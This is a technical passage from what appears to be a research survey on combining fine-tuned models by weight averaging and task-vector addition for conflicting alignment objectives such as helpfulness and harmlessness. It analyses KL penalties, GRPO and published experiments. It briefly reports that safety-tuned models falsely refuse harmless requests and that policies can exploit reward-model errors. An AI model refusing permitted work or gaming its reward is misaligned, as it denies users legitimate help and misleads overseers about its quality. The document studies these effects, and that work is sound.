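Jin and colleagues looked for a part of the network that behaves almost linearly without linearisation, and chose the transformer's attention modules, which let each token or image patch draw on the others. They fine-tuned only those modules. For the smallest CLIP classifier, merging models fine-tuned this way gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method trained only 64 million of 222 million weights and took about 10 minutes, compared with 41 for the linearised model.

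*Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida et al., 2024) adds a fine-tuning penalty on τJp, the product of a task vector with the network's gradients, which has to be zero on the other tasks' inputs. Yoshida et al. report less interference and no need to tune the coefficients. Computing the penalty requires the other tasks' data, which a developer may not have.

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. In a linearised model, the average squared change that τ_2 makes to the outputs on the first task's inputs is α_2² τ_2ᵀG_1τ_2. The matrix G_1 is the average of JᵀJ over those inputs, where J is the matrix of gradients at the reference weights. Whoever holds the first task's data can compute G_1 once and share this summary instead of the data. G_1 has a row and a column for every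 weight in the network, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it layer by layer with Kronecker products of two small matrices. Estimating these for all eight image tasks took four minutes.

Porrello and colleagues compare these methods on the same eight image tasks, using the smallest CLIP classifier, and on six tests of sentence understanding, using T5-base, a small language model.

| Fine-tuning method | Image tasks, task vectors added in full | Image tasks, best coefficient | Language tasks, best coefficient |
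|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| Linearised | 76.7% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Attention modules only | 22.5% | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Penalty of Yoshida and colleagues | 85.0% | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| Penalty of Porrello and colleagues | 85.8% | 86.0% | 78.7% |

Separate models, one per task, averaged 90.9% on the image tasks and 85.9% on the language tasks. Adding ordinary task vectors without scaling them gave 32.0%, compared with 48.4% for the untouched pre-trained model, so unscaled addition can hurt performance without disentanglement. With either penalty, unscaled addition came within a point of the result with the best coefficient.

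The language results are weaker and less consistent. Jin and colleagues tested Flan-T5-base, an instruction-tuned version of T5-base, on seven language tasks. Average accuracy was 85.3% for attention-only fine-tuning, 77.8% for linearised fine-tuning and 73.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. In the table, though, attention-only fine-tuning does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on T5-base. The two experiments used different models and different tasks, so we can't tell which explains the discrepancy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found low disentanglement error around the pre-trained T5-base for one pair of tasks, judging film reviews and answering questions. All these experiments used small models and tasks with known correct answers, and none trained on the output of a reward model.

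Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute disentanglement to *task-feature specialisation*, meaning that the network relies on different internal features for different tasks. If fine-tuning on one task changes only the weights of that task's features, and the other task's outputs do not depend on those features, then the product τ_2ᵀ∇f is zero and the linearised model is disentangled.

Liu, Yin and colleagues also argue that specialisation makes the columns of each weight matrix perpendicular, and find that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster tightly around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence for specialisation, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly perpendicular, yet randomly initialised networks fail at task addition. They treat the angles as a clue rather than a cause.

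OrthoReg adds a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight *update* to be perpendicular and of unit length. With the smallest CLIP classifier, it raised merged accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4%. Normalised accuracy, which divides the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of a single-task model, rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9%. Dividing merged accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests that the single-task models averaged roughly 91% without the penalty and 78% with it, so much of the improvement in normalised accuracy comes from weaker single-task models. The main experiments cover only image classifiers.

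### Separate prompts: add the task vectors

None of this work addresses how disentanglement would affect conflicting alignment objectives. The effect depends on whether the objectives apply to the same prompts.

Suppose that reward r_1 scores only responses to prompts in D_1 and reward r_2 only responses to prompts in D_2. Let J_i be the penalised score for reward i, averaged only over the prompts in D_i, and let each endpoint model θ_i maximise its own J_i. For a language model, the input at each step is the prompt plus the text so far, so D_i has to include partial responses as well. If the model is disentangled at coefficients of 1, then

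J_1(θ_0 + τ_1 + τ_2) = J_1(θ_0 + τ_1) = J_1(θ_1)

because the sum behaves on D_1 exactly as the first endpoint does. In the same way, J_2(θ_0 + τ_1 + τ_2) = J_2(θ_2). The sum reaches the maximum of both scores at once, so it is the best model for every preference. The Pareto front is a single point and there is no trade-off.

An average behaves on D_1 like θ_0 + λ_1 τ_1, which is only part of the way from θ_0 to θ_1. It can't beat θ_1 on the first score, and it generally scores below the corresponding endpoint on both. If each J_i is quadratic along its task vector, the average loses a share (1 − λ_i)² of the gain from fine-tuning, the same rule as for endpoints that stop early. With eight equal coefficients, the share lost is 77%.

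For example, suppose each objective has one prompt with two possible responses, which earn rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model picks each response half the time, and β is 0.5. The model has a separate weight for each prompt, equal to the log-odds of the better response.

| Model | Coefficients on τ_1 and τ_2 | J_1 | J_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| First endpoint | 1 and 0 | 0.717 | 0.500 |
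| Second endpoint | 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.717 |
| Average | ½ and ½ | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Sum | 1 and 1 | 0.717 | 0.717 |

The sum dominates every point on the curve of averages, including both endpoints. A plot of the averages alone would not show this, because they trace a smooth curve that looks like a Pareto front. The midpoint is well above the chord between the endpoints, which passes through 0.608. Claim 1 holds at the midpoint, but claims 2 and 3 fail.

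Real networks are only approximately disentangled, and the KL version of the disentanglement error gives the cost exactly. If π_i is the optimal policy for J_i, the earlier identity says that any policy π falls short of the maximum of J_i by β KL(π‖π_i). Applying this to the sum and adding up the two objectives gives

[J_1(θ_1) − J_1(θ_0 + τ_1 + τ_2)] + [J_2(θ_2) − J_2(θ_0 + τ_1 + τ_2)] = β ξ(1, 1)

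where dist is the KL divergence from the summed model to the endpoint. In the example, the average has a divergence of 0.083 from each endpoint on that endpoint's own prompt. If interference moved the sum further than this from both endpoints, averaging would be better.

The result also depends on how the developer counts the KL penalty. If a single penalty covers a fixed mixture of prompts, with a share q_i from objective i, the weighted objective is Σ (w_i R_i − β q_i K_i), where K_i is the KL divergence on the prompts in D_i. As w_i rises, the optimum moves further from the reference on that objective's prompts, so there is a trade-off again. If the log-probabilities are also linear in the weights, the best coefficient on τ_i is w_i/q_i. With prompts split evenly between two objectives, this is 2w_i, so the coefficients sum to 2 and interpolation with λ = w goes only half as far as it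 should.

### Shared prompts: linearity matters instead

An answer often has to be both helpful and harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a study of safety training at OpenAI, scored responses to ChatGPT prompts for both safety and helpfulness, whether the prompt's intent was benign, malicious or *dual-use* (open to both harmless and harmful purposes).

Weight disentanglement does not apply here, because its definition assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common. Forcing it onto a shared prompt x would require

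f(x; θ_0 + α_1 τ_1) = f(x; θ_0 + α_2 τ_2)

for all coefficients in the range. Setting α_1 = 0 shows that τ_2 can't change the output at all, and setting α_2 = 0 shows the same for τ_1. Neither objective could have any effect.

If both tasks use the same prompts, the disentanglement penalty τ_2ᵀG_1τ_2 measures how much τ_2 changes the outputs on task 2's own prompts. Adding it to training would then act much like a second KL penalty and hold the model near the reference.

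On shared prompts, linearity of the log-probabilities makes the plain average optimal when the rewards lie in the span of the features. Under the same conditions, adding the task vectors in full gives a policy proportional to π_0 exp((r_1 + r_2)/β), which is the best policy for equal preferences with half the intended penalty, β/2. In the three-answer case, the sum picks the compromise answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 91% for the average. The average reward rises from 0.773 to 0.799, but the weighted objective falls from 0.700 to 0.692 because the policy has moved too far from the reference.

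### Harmful and ordinary prompts together

Real training data usually mix the two situations. Only harmlessness matters on plainly harmful prompts, only helpfulness matters on ordinary ones, and both matter on others. If the log-probabilities are linear and each task vector has no effect on prompts where only the other objective matters, then with equal preferences the ideal coefficient on each vector is 1 on prompts where one objective matters and ½ on prompts where both do. But a merged model must use one value for all prompts.

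For small errors the loss grows with the square of the miss. If both vectors get the same coefficient α, the total loss is roughly a(1 − α)² + b(α − ½)². Here a and b grow with how common the separate and shared prompts are and with how much the rewards vary on them. The best compromise is

α = (a + b/2) / (a + b)

which is 0.75 when a = b. The coefficients then sum to 1.5, so neither averaging nor full addition is right, and some loss remains on both kinds of prompt. The coefficient of 0.63 that beat plain averaging for the three merged specialists of Liu, Zhuang and colleagues also lies between the average and the sum, though interference between the specialists could explain it too.

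A developer could avoid the conflict by training harmlessness only on harmful prompts and helpfulness only on ordinary ones. But this rules out the kind of improvement that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports. A model trained to give the most helpful safe answer scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale of 1 to 4, than a model trained to refuse, and was about as safe. Training a helpfulness vector only on ordinary prompts would not reward helpful, safe answers to malicious ones.

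Splitting the prompts also does not keep the effects of training separate. Safety-tuned models sometimes refuse harmless requests (false refusal), which means the harmlessness vector changes outputs outside its own domain. The kernel account suggests why this is hard to avoid. A question about how to kill a computer process shares much of its wording with a violent request, so the gradients on the two prompts are unlikely to be orthogonal.

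*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies false refusals by changing the safety responses used in training. It splits each response into a stock refusal and a rationale, then moves the refusal, removes either part, or makes the rationale generic or specific to the request. These changes are relevant to how well a model learns to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. A harmlessness vector must make this distinction to act only on harmful prompts.

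## How close does interpolation come to retraining in experiments?

Real networks only partly meet the theorems' conditions, so experiments are needed to test how well averaging works in practice. The usual experiment plots the scores of averaged models alongside those of models retrained at several preferences.

Comparison with retrained models can show that a weight-averaged model is not Pareto-optimal, but it can't confirm that one is. If a retrained model scores higher on every reward, those scores are attainable, so the averaged model is not on the front. If no retrained model does, the averaged model may still be well short of the front, because training may also have missed better models.

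### Summaries with two rewards

Rame and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7b to follow instructions. They then trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, using a KL penalty of strength 0.05. They changed only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the network's layers. On Reuters news and again on Reddit posts, they trained one endpoint for completeness and one for factual accuracy, and retrained the model at a range of preferences.

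The averaged models scored above the straight line between the endpoints on both datasets, which supports claim 1. Whole fronts were compared by hypervolume, which here is the area between a front and an ideal point beyond it, so smaller is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for the averages and 0.340 for retraining, so interpolation was about 8% worse. On Reddit, the areas were 1.176 and 1.186, so interpolation was less than 1% better.

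These numbers are relevant to claims 2 and 3, and they are compatible with the averages being nearly as good as anything training produces. But the percentages mean little on their own, because moving the ideal point further out adds area to both figures and makes any difference look smaller. A gain in one part of the front can also offset a loss in another when both are summed into a single area. The area also doesn't depend on which λ produced which point, so it can't test claim 4.

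Rame and colleagues ran three more language tasks with LLaMA-7b: answering Stack Exchange questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. They retrained only with the two rewards weighted equally, and the curve of weight-averaged models passed through the retrained point. But both reward models in each pair were general measures of whether an answer is adequate, so these tasks show little about objectives that conflict.

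Shi and colleagues repeated the Reddit comparison with Llama-2-7B, PPO and reward models for the same two qualities. They used 11 preferences in steps of 0.1 and always set λ = w, so their interpolation results depend on claim 4 as well as claim 3. They also tested logit averaging, their method of combining the endpoint models' predictions for each token. It generally outperformed both interpolation and retraining.

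Weight averaging and logit averaging would give the same model if the logits were linear in the weights, so any gap between them beyond sampling noise comes from nonlinearity. A gap between logit averaging and retraining has other causes, such as endpoint models that are not optimal for their rewards.

### When the rewards conflict

Rame and colleagues also varied the rewards in image captioning, which takes less compute. They fine-tuned one of the best captioning networks then available for six epochs with a variant of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The rewards were standard metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones. With BLEU1, which measures the precision of single words, and ROUGE, which emphasises recall, as the two rewards, interpolation and retraining both reached a hypervolume of 0.140.

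They tested claim 4 on this pair. For each preference, they compared the average with λ = w and the average with λ chosen on held-out data against the best available. Both came close. This is the most direct support for matching in their experiments, but it covers only one pair of metrics, which already overlap.

Other pairs of rewards gave different results. The averaged models clearly outperformed the retrained ones on BLEU4 (which counts matching four-word sequences) and ROUGE, which behave more alike. Retraining did better when one of the rewards was METEOR, so claim 2 fails for that pair.

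Image generation followed the same pattern. The experiments used a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, with 2.2 billion weights. With two reward models for aesthetic quality, ava and cafe, the weight-averaged models beat the retrained ones. When Rame and colleagues added a third reward for images that a detector considers safe, the model retrained on all three rewards scored higher than the weight-averaged model. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with the other two.

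Shi and colleagues tested rewards closer to those that alignment researchers care about. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conversations with an assistant and used PPO to train one endpoint model each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Logit averaging clearly beat interpolation for every pair of rewards. Retraining beat logit averaging for the pair of harmlessness and humour, so it beat interpolation there too. They report these results as plots without hypervolumes, so readers can only estimate the size of the gaps by eye.

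Their safety experiment used Alpaca-7B and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. One endpoint was trained on judgements of which response was better overall, the other on judgements of which was safer. Again, logit averaging generally did better than interpolation, and a retraining method for DPO did slightly better than logit averaging.

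In one image experiment, Rame and colleagues trained a model to draw a box around an object named in a text, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. The rewards therefore applied to separate inputs, as in the discussion of disentanglement. Averaging the weights of the three endpoint models equally only recovered the accuracy of the starting model. Adding the task vectors at full strength would be the natural alternative if they didn't interfere, but they did, since training on small objects made the model worse on large ones. Retraining on all three sizes did no better than the starting model either, so a tie with retraining is little evidence of how good the averages were.

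### Three objectives at equal preferences

Shi and colleagues also combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in one model. They compared interpolation with logit averaging but not with a retrained model. With the three objectives weighted equally, logit averaging had a weighted score of 0.44 and interpolation 0.39, which they report as a 12.8% improvement for logit averaging.

The percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scales, so the scores behind it are more informative. If every score were higher by 1, the same gap would be 1.44 against 1.39, or 3.6%. The last column and the fourth row below are simple averages of the reported scores.

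| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness endpoint | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness endpoint | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour endpoint | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Mean of the three endpoints | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Averaged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Averaged logits | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Claim 1 requires the averaged weights to score at least as high as the fourth row in every column. They score lower on harmlessness, humour and the average of the three objectives. Shortfalls also occur at unequal preferences. At all ten mixed preferences that Shi and colleagues tried, the interpolated model scored below the λ-weighted mean of the endpoints on at least one objective, though at one preference the gap was only about 0.02.

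The humour endpoint alone averages 0.66, well above both mixtures. At each of the other nine mixed preferences, one of the three endpoint models also has a higher weighted score than either mixture. Matching therefore fails badly for these raw rewards. For equal preferences, even the interpolated model with coefficients (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) averages 0.61, much better than the one with equal coefficients.

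This does not contradict the KL theorem, because the theorem concerns scores after the KL penalty. With exact endpoints, the geometric mixture has the highest weighted objective of any policy. That can hold here only if the humour endpoint's KL penalty, which measures its distance from the reference model, is at least 0.22 larger than the mixture's. The table omits the penalties, so this can't be checked from it. A developer who judged models by reward-model scores alone would choose the humour endpoint for all four preferences in the table that lean towards humour or weight the objectives equally.

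Interpolation had the higher weighted score at three of the ten preferences, two of which put most of the importance on helpfulness. At equal coefficients, the interpolated model was also more helpful than the mean of the endpoints, but worse on the other two objectives. This may be because the weight changes from the helpfulness run dominate the average. If so, smaller coefficients on that endpoint would restore the balance.

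In another experiment by Shi and colleagues, weight averaging failed in a different way, scoring below every endpoint on two of the three qualities they were trained for. They used DPO to train three versions of Mistral-7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped early. The equal average of the weights scored 41.9 on verbosity, against 44.4 to 44.9 for the endpoints, and 39.5 on complexity, against 40.5 to 41.0. Logit averaging scored higher than every endpoint on both, with 45.6 on verbosity and 41.3 on complexity.

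### Starting without pre-training

Longer training moves the endpoints further apart, which could break interpolation. To test this, Rame and colleagues doubled the training, from two epochs to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. The averaged models still performed well, and the team concluded that a shared pre-trained start is the only condition interpolation needs. But doubling is a mild test, and it bears mainly on claim 1.

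In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead removed the pre-training. They studied a simulated running robot and two scripted "teachers" who compare pairs of its movements. Teacher A gives speed an importance of 0.6 and saving energy 0.4, and Teacher B does the reverse. They trained a reward model on each teacher's comparisons, then trained a control policy on each reward model with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour alongside the task. The two policies shared "the same initialization", and the description mentions no earlier training on a task. They then averaged all the weights of the two policies and measured the true returns over five random seeds.

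| λ | Return for Teacher A | Return for Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The policies at 0.2 and 0.8 beat the three between them for both teachers, so those three are not Pareto-optimal and claim 2 fails. The table leaves out the endpoints, so it isn't a strict test of claim 1. But the midpoint policy reaches only a third of the values halfway along a straight line from 0.2 to 0.8, which are about 2,380 and 1,517.

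The averaged policies ran badly, but conflict between the two objectives is an unlikely explanation. Teacher A's return stayed at about 1.6 times Teacher B's as λ changed, and both collapsed together, so changing λ did not trade one off against the other. The two rewards were also very similar, and interpolation did best with similar rewards in the captioning experiments.

Adikari and colleagues' own method comes close to retraining a policy on the weighted reward, which they did not do for this test. It trains six policies together, each on a different weighting of the learned rewards. Its best compromise scores 4,886 on a welfare measure that gives two-thirds of the importance to the worse-off teacher. The same formula gives 605 for the averaged policy at λ = 0.5 and 1,841 for the best averaged policy, at λ = 0.8. Part of the gap arises because they scored their own method by its best run,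 but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Averaging seems to work only if the models stay in a shared, linearly connected region of weight space. This agrees with what Frankle and colleagues found for copies of an image classifier trained separately from the same random initialisation.

Interpolation came close to retraining in a robot experiment by Rame and colleagues. They trained a simulated humanoid for 500 million steps on a reward for speed with a small penalty for effort. They then fine-tuned two copies of that policy for 100 million steps each, one for speed alone and one with a penalty ten times as large. Averaging the weights of these two gave policies that scored above the straight line between the two policies' results, and a policy retrained on an equal mix of the two rewards was only slightly better than the curve of averages. The network had six layers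 of 512 units, so interpolation can work without a very large model.

The two experiments also differ in the robot, the algorithm and how the researchers obtained the rewards, so they support the view that pre-training is what matters but don't isolate its effect. A cleaner test would run the *LEMUR* experiment twice, once from random weights and once from a policy that can already run.

Shi and colleagues found another way to break the correspondence between networks. A transformer's attention layers multiply two sets of weights together, so reversing the sign of both leaves every output unchanged. They took two T5-large language models, fine-tuned for relevance and for factual accuracy, and reversed these signs in the last two layers of one. Interpolation had performed about as well as logit averaging before the change, but fell noticeably behind afterward. There is no reason to expect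 ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start to reverse signs this way. But the experiment shows that the endpoints' scores can't predict whether averaging the endpoints' weights will work, because the altered model scored exactly the same as the original.

### How good is the retrained model?

Where the averaged models beat the retrained ones, retraining had missed part of the front. Rame and colleagues speculate that averaging also smooths out some of the noise in individual training runs. They add that retraining can run into trouble because the gradients of two rewards can conflict and the rewards can vary on very different scales. One published method for resolving gradient conflicts failed in their experiments.

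The endpoints can also fall short of maximising their own rewards. In the image-generation experiment, averages with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 scored higher than the ava endpoint on the ava reward, so that endpoint had not maximised it. Training was a single round of generating 10,000 images, keeping the better half and fine-tuning on those, with higher-scoring images given more weight, so beating a model retrained this way is a modest achievement.

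Equal hypervolumes can also mislead. Interpolation and retraining had equal hypervolumes for BLEU1 and ROUGE, but when Rame and colleagues averaged the model retrained at the even preference with each endpoint, the new averages improved on the front from the endpoints alone. Better models were therefore available nearby, so neither claim 2 nor claim 3 holds exactly. They acknowledge this as a limit on Hypothesis 2 and suggest averaging with a retrained model as a practical remedy when a developer can do an extra training run.

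Small differences between fronts are hard to interpret because results vary with the random seed. When Rame and colleagues trained two endpoints each for BLEU1 and ROUGE with different seeds, the fronts moved somewhat, but the averaged models stayed above the chord every time. A retrained front built from one run per preference has this noise at every point, so an 8% difference in area could be partly luck.

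Their measure of efficiency takes the reward a user would get from the best of 11 interpolated models, averages it over all preferences, and compares it with the same average for the best of M retrained models. Retraining caught up only when M was well above two, so interpolation does save training runs. But much of the saving comes from having more models to choose from, and the comparison doesn't show that any single interpolated model is as good as the one retrained for the same preference.

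Rame and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both scored language models with the same reward models used to train them. Over-optimisation therefore affects both retrained and averaged policies, because either kind scores higher if it exploits an error in a reward model. Shi and colleagues warn that higher rewards alone do not fully justify a new method. They could not directly measure how far logit averaging had moved from the reference model, so they printed example responses. Rame and colleagues checked their summaries with perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Perplexity moved steadily from one endpoint's value to the other's as λ changed, with no sign that averaging made the text worse.

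That check covers text quality, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty, which both groups left out of their plots. A retrained model may therefore look better than an averaged one only because it drifted further from the reference. The plots also come from 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023, and the gap may differ for larger models trained for longer.

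## Which assumptions does real RLHF break?

The endpoint runs were closely matched in the experiments that favour interpolation. For each language task, Rame and colleagues trained every endpoint on the same prompts with the same KL strength (0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for the rest). The log-linear theorem assumes shared prompts and a shared KL strength, along with several other conditions that a developer can easily break by tuning each run for its own reward. Breaking some of these conditions only changes the correct λ, but breaking others moves the optimum off the line between the endpoints.

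### Equal penalty strengths

Suppose that run i uses its own penalty strength β_i. In a log-linear model whose features capture the rewards, the endpoint is θ_0 + a_i/β_i, and averaging gives a policy proportional to π_0 exp(Σ λ_i r_i/β_i). This is the optimum for preference w at some common strength β if λ_i/β_i = w_i/β for every i. Since the λ_i sum to 1, that fixes both unknowns:

λ_i = w_i β_i / (Σ_j w_j β_j), with β = Σ_j w_j β_j

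If β_1 = 1, β_2 = 0.25 and the two objectives are weighted equally, the correct interpolation coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2, and the effective β is 0.625. The second run moved four times as far per unit of reward, so its coefficient should be a quarter of the first run's.

When the runs use different penalties β_j for drift from the reference model, every average of their models is still optimal for some preference, provided each score uses the penalty of its own run. The weighted sum of the scores then penalizes drift with a coefficient of exactly Σ w_j β_j. However, the averaging weights no longer match the preference weights w_j. The effective β also varies between the averaged models. If the two runs use β = 1 and β = 0.25, it falls from 1 to 0.25 as the preference moves from the first reward to the second.

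Unequal regularization strengths arise easily. *LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) describes choosing β as requiring delicate and expensive sweeps, and a team that sweeps separately for each reward will usually end up with different values. Using the same KL divergence limit for every reward, instead of the same β, also leads to unequal strengths. For small updates, the divergence is about v_i/(2β_i²), where v_i is the variance of reward i over the reference model's responses, so holding the divergence constant makes β_i proportional to the reward's standard deviation.

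### Rewards that the training code rescales

Rescaling a reward by hand is harmless if the developer restates the preferences in the new units, but it is harder to correct for when the training code does it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models with reinforcement learning, samples several responses to each prompt and compares them. In the version that Gan and Zhu use, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation σ.

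Dividing by σ changes the effective KL penalty because GRPO adds the penalty to the loss. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, as Lambert explains, and dividing that whole penalised reward by σ would leave the balance between reward and penalty unchanged. GRPO divides only the reward, and maximising r/σ − β KL is the same as maximising r − βσ KL, so the effective penalty strength is βσ.

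For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability p, σ is about √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, which gives 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.01. If the model meets one objective half the time and the other 1% of the time, the run for the first objective has five times the effective β of the run for the second. With equal preferences, the right coefficients are then about 0.83 and 0.17. These coefficients hold only at the start of training, because σ differs between prompts and changes as the model improves.

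The normalisation also distorts the comparison with retraining. With two rewards of equal σ, correlation ρ and equal preferences, the weighted reward has a standard deviation of σ√((1 + ρ)/2). At ρ = −0.5 this is σ/2, so normalising gives a retrained model half the effective penalty of the endpoints. The retrained model can then drift further and score higher on raw reward without doing better on the endpoints' training objective.

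### One set of prompts

Helpfulness and harmlessness invite separate prompts. If each endpoint run uses only its own kind, the penalty measures drift only on that kind.

Close to the reference model, with u = θ − θ_0 and a strong penalty, the score of run i is approximately

J_i(u) ≈ constant + g_iᵀu − ½β uᵀF_i u

where g_i is the slope of the reward and F_i is the Fisher matrix averaged over the prompts of run i. With shared prompts, F_1 = F_2 and the penalty supplies the same curvature to both scores. With different prompts it does not, and the general quadratic formula applies, with its matrix-valued coefficients.

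With shared prompts, the share of the gain that averaging loses falls as 1/β², so a stronger penalty helps. With different prompts, the gain and the loss both shrink as 1/β, so the share stays the same however large β is.

Consider an example with two weights, where g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (0, 1). On the first run's prompts, the outputs respond weakly to the first weight and strongly to the second, so F_1 has diagonal entries 1 and 4. On the second run's prompts, the sensitivities are reversed, so F_2 has diagonal entries 4 and 1. The scores below are changes from the reference model, in units of 1/β.

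| Model | βu | J_1 | J_2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First endpoint | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Second endpoint | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Midpoint | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Optimum, w = 0.5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The midpoint of the two runs is worse than the initial model. Each run changed a weight that had little effect on its own prompts but a large effect on the other run's prompts, where no penalty applied during training. Multiplying both task vectors by 0.2 reaches the optimum, but no average of the two models can, because its coefficients must sum to 1 and these sum to 0.4.

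This is the reverse of the disentangled case, where the best coefficients sum to 2. Which case better describes real language models is an empirical question, and there seem to be no experiments that change the prompts while holding the rewards fixed. Merging the three specialists of Liu, Zhuang and colleagues worked best with coefficients summing to more than 1, but none of their skills conflicts with another the way harmlessness can conflict with helpfulness.

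### A penalty with the right gradient

A KL term in the loss does not guarantee that training maximises the KL-regularised objective. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO estimates its KL penalty on responses sampled from a slightly older policy, without the importance weight that would correct for this. The resulting gradient is therefore not, in general, the gradient of the intended objective.

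Let q = π_0/π_θ be the ratio of the reference probability to the current one. GRPO estimates the penalty as q − 1 − log q, which averages to KL(π_θ‖π_0) over the current policy's responses. For a fixed response, the gradient of this estimate is (1 − q)s, where s is the gradient of log π_θ. Under π_θ, the average of s is zero, and the average of qs equals the average of s under π_0. The average gradient is therefore minus the average of s under π_0, which is the gradient of KL(π_0‖π_θ), the divergence in the opposite direction.

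This is exact only for the first update after sampling, when the sampling policy and the current policy are the same. To the extent that it describes the whole run, GRPO's endpoints solve a different problem. Shi and colleagues showed that the best policy for that penalty combines the reciprocals of the endpoint probabilities, so the geometric mixture is no longer the right target.

In the three-answer example from the KL section, reversing the penalty and keeping β at 0.1 gives a first endpoint with probabilities of 83%, 3% and 14%, which look similar to the earlier 88%, 0.004% and 12%. The best policy for equal preferences still gives the compromise answer 80%, but the geometric mixture of the endpoints gives it only 30%, less than the reference model does. The mixture relies on each endpoint strongly suppressing the other's most likely answer, which the reversed penalty prevents.

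Another version of the penalty may have almost no effect. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for materials science with GRPO, estimates the divergence as the average of log π_θ − log π_0 over the sampled tokens and adds it to the loss. The estimate has the right value, but its gradient is s, which averages to about zero over the policy's own responses. The paper still reports that the term restrains drift, so the code may differ from the formula, or later updates on the same batch may matter. PPO avoids the problem by putting the penalty in the reward, where it multiplies s and gives the correct gradient. Rame et al. and Shi et al. both trained their main language-model endpoints with PPO, so their results may not carry over to endpoints trained with GRPO.

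### Training with no penalty

It is uncertain how often current training drops the KL penalty, and a few papers are not enough to settle it. Gan and Zhu describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as the standard sequence, but their own method removes the penalty and instead averages the logits of the trained policy with those of the frozen reference policy. CatalyticMLLM keeps a penalty, and so does *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), which penalizes departures from a fixed reference policy.

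Gan and Zhu's method beat GRPO started from the fine-tuned model, both at β = 0.01 and at β = 0. They take the result at β = 0 as a sign that the policy drifts away from the fine-tuned model and forgets what it had learned.

Without a KL penalty, a reward usually has no maximum at finite weights, so the endpoint depends on the path that training takes and on where it stops. This is a problem for interpolation, but averaging still works if training follows natural gradient ascent in a log-linear model and the reward is in the span of the model's features, with coefficients a. The gradient of the average reward at θ is then F(θ)a, where F(θ) is the Fisher matrix. Natural gradient ascent multiplies this gradient by the inverse of F(θ), so it always moves in the direction a. After time t, the weights are θ_0 + ta, which is the KL-regularised optimum for β = 1/t. Two runs of equal length therefore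 satisfy the theorem exactly, even though neither uses a KL penalty.

Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. If the three-answer model starts from equal probabilities and follows the plain gradient of the first reward until the first answer reaches 90% probability, numerical integration gives the second answer 2% and the third, the compromise, 8%. Averaging this endpoint with its mirror image for the second reward produces a model that gives the compromise answer 24%, compared with 91% when the KL-trained endpoints are averaged. This model's average reward is 0.572, below the reference model's 0.600. As the second answer becomes rare, its gradient shrinks, so ordinary gradient ascent stops lowering its probability long before natural gradient ascent would.

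PPO and GRPO limit the size of each policy update, which should bring them closer to the natural gradient than plain gradient ascent is, but it is unclear how close. If training continues until each endpoint always gives the answer that scores highest on its own objective, the endpoints contain no information about which compromise is good. Shi and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that no method of combining such endpoints can reliably come close to the best policy.

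### Endpoints at their optimum

If training moves straight towards the optimum, stopping early is like using a stronger penalty. A run that covers a fraction s_i of the way ends at θ_0 + s_i a_i/β, which is the exact optimum for a penalty of β/s_i. If all the runs cover the same fraction s, their average is the optimum for β/s, and matching holds. Otherwise, the right λ_i is proportional to w_i/s_i. For example, if one run covers 90% of its path and the other 45%, equal preferences require coefficients of 1/3 and 2/3.

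Giving every run the same number of steps does not make the fractions equal. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, concisely and clearly. They found that the easier objectives level off while the harder ones are still improving. They trained on all the objectives in a single run, but the objectives would differ in difficulty in separate runs too.

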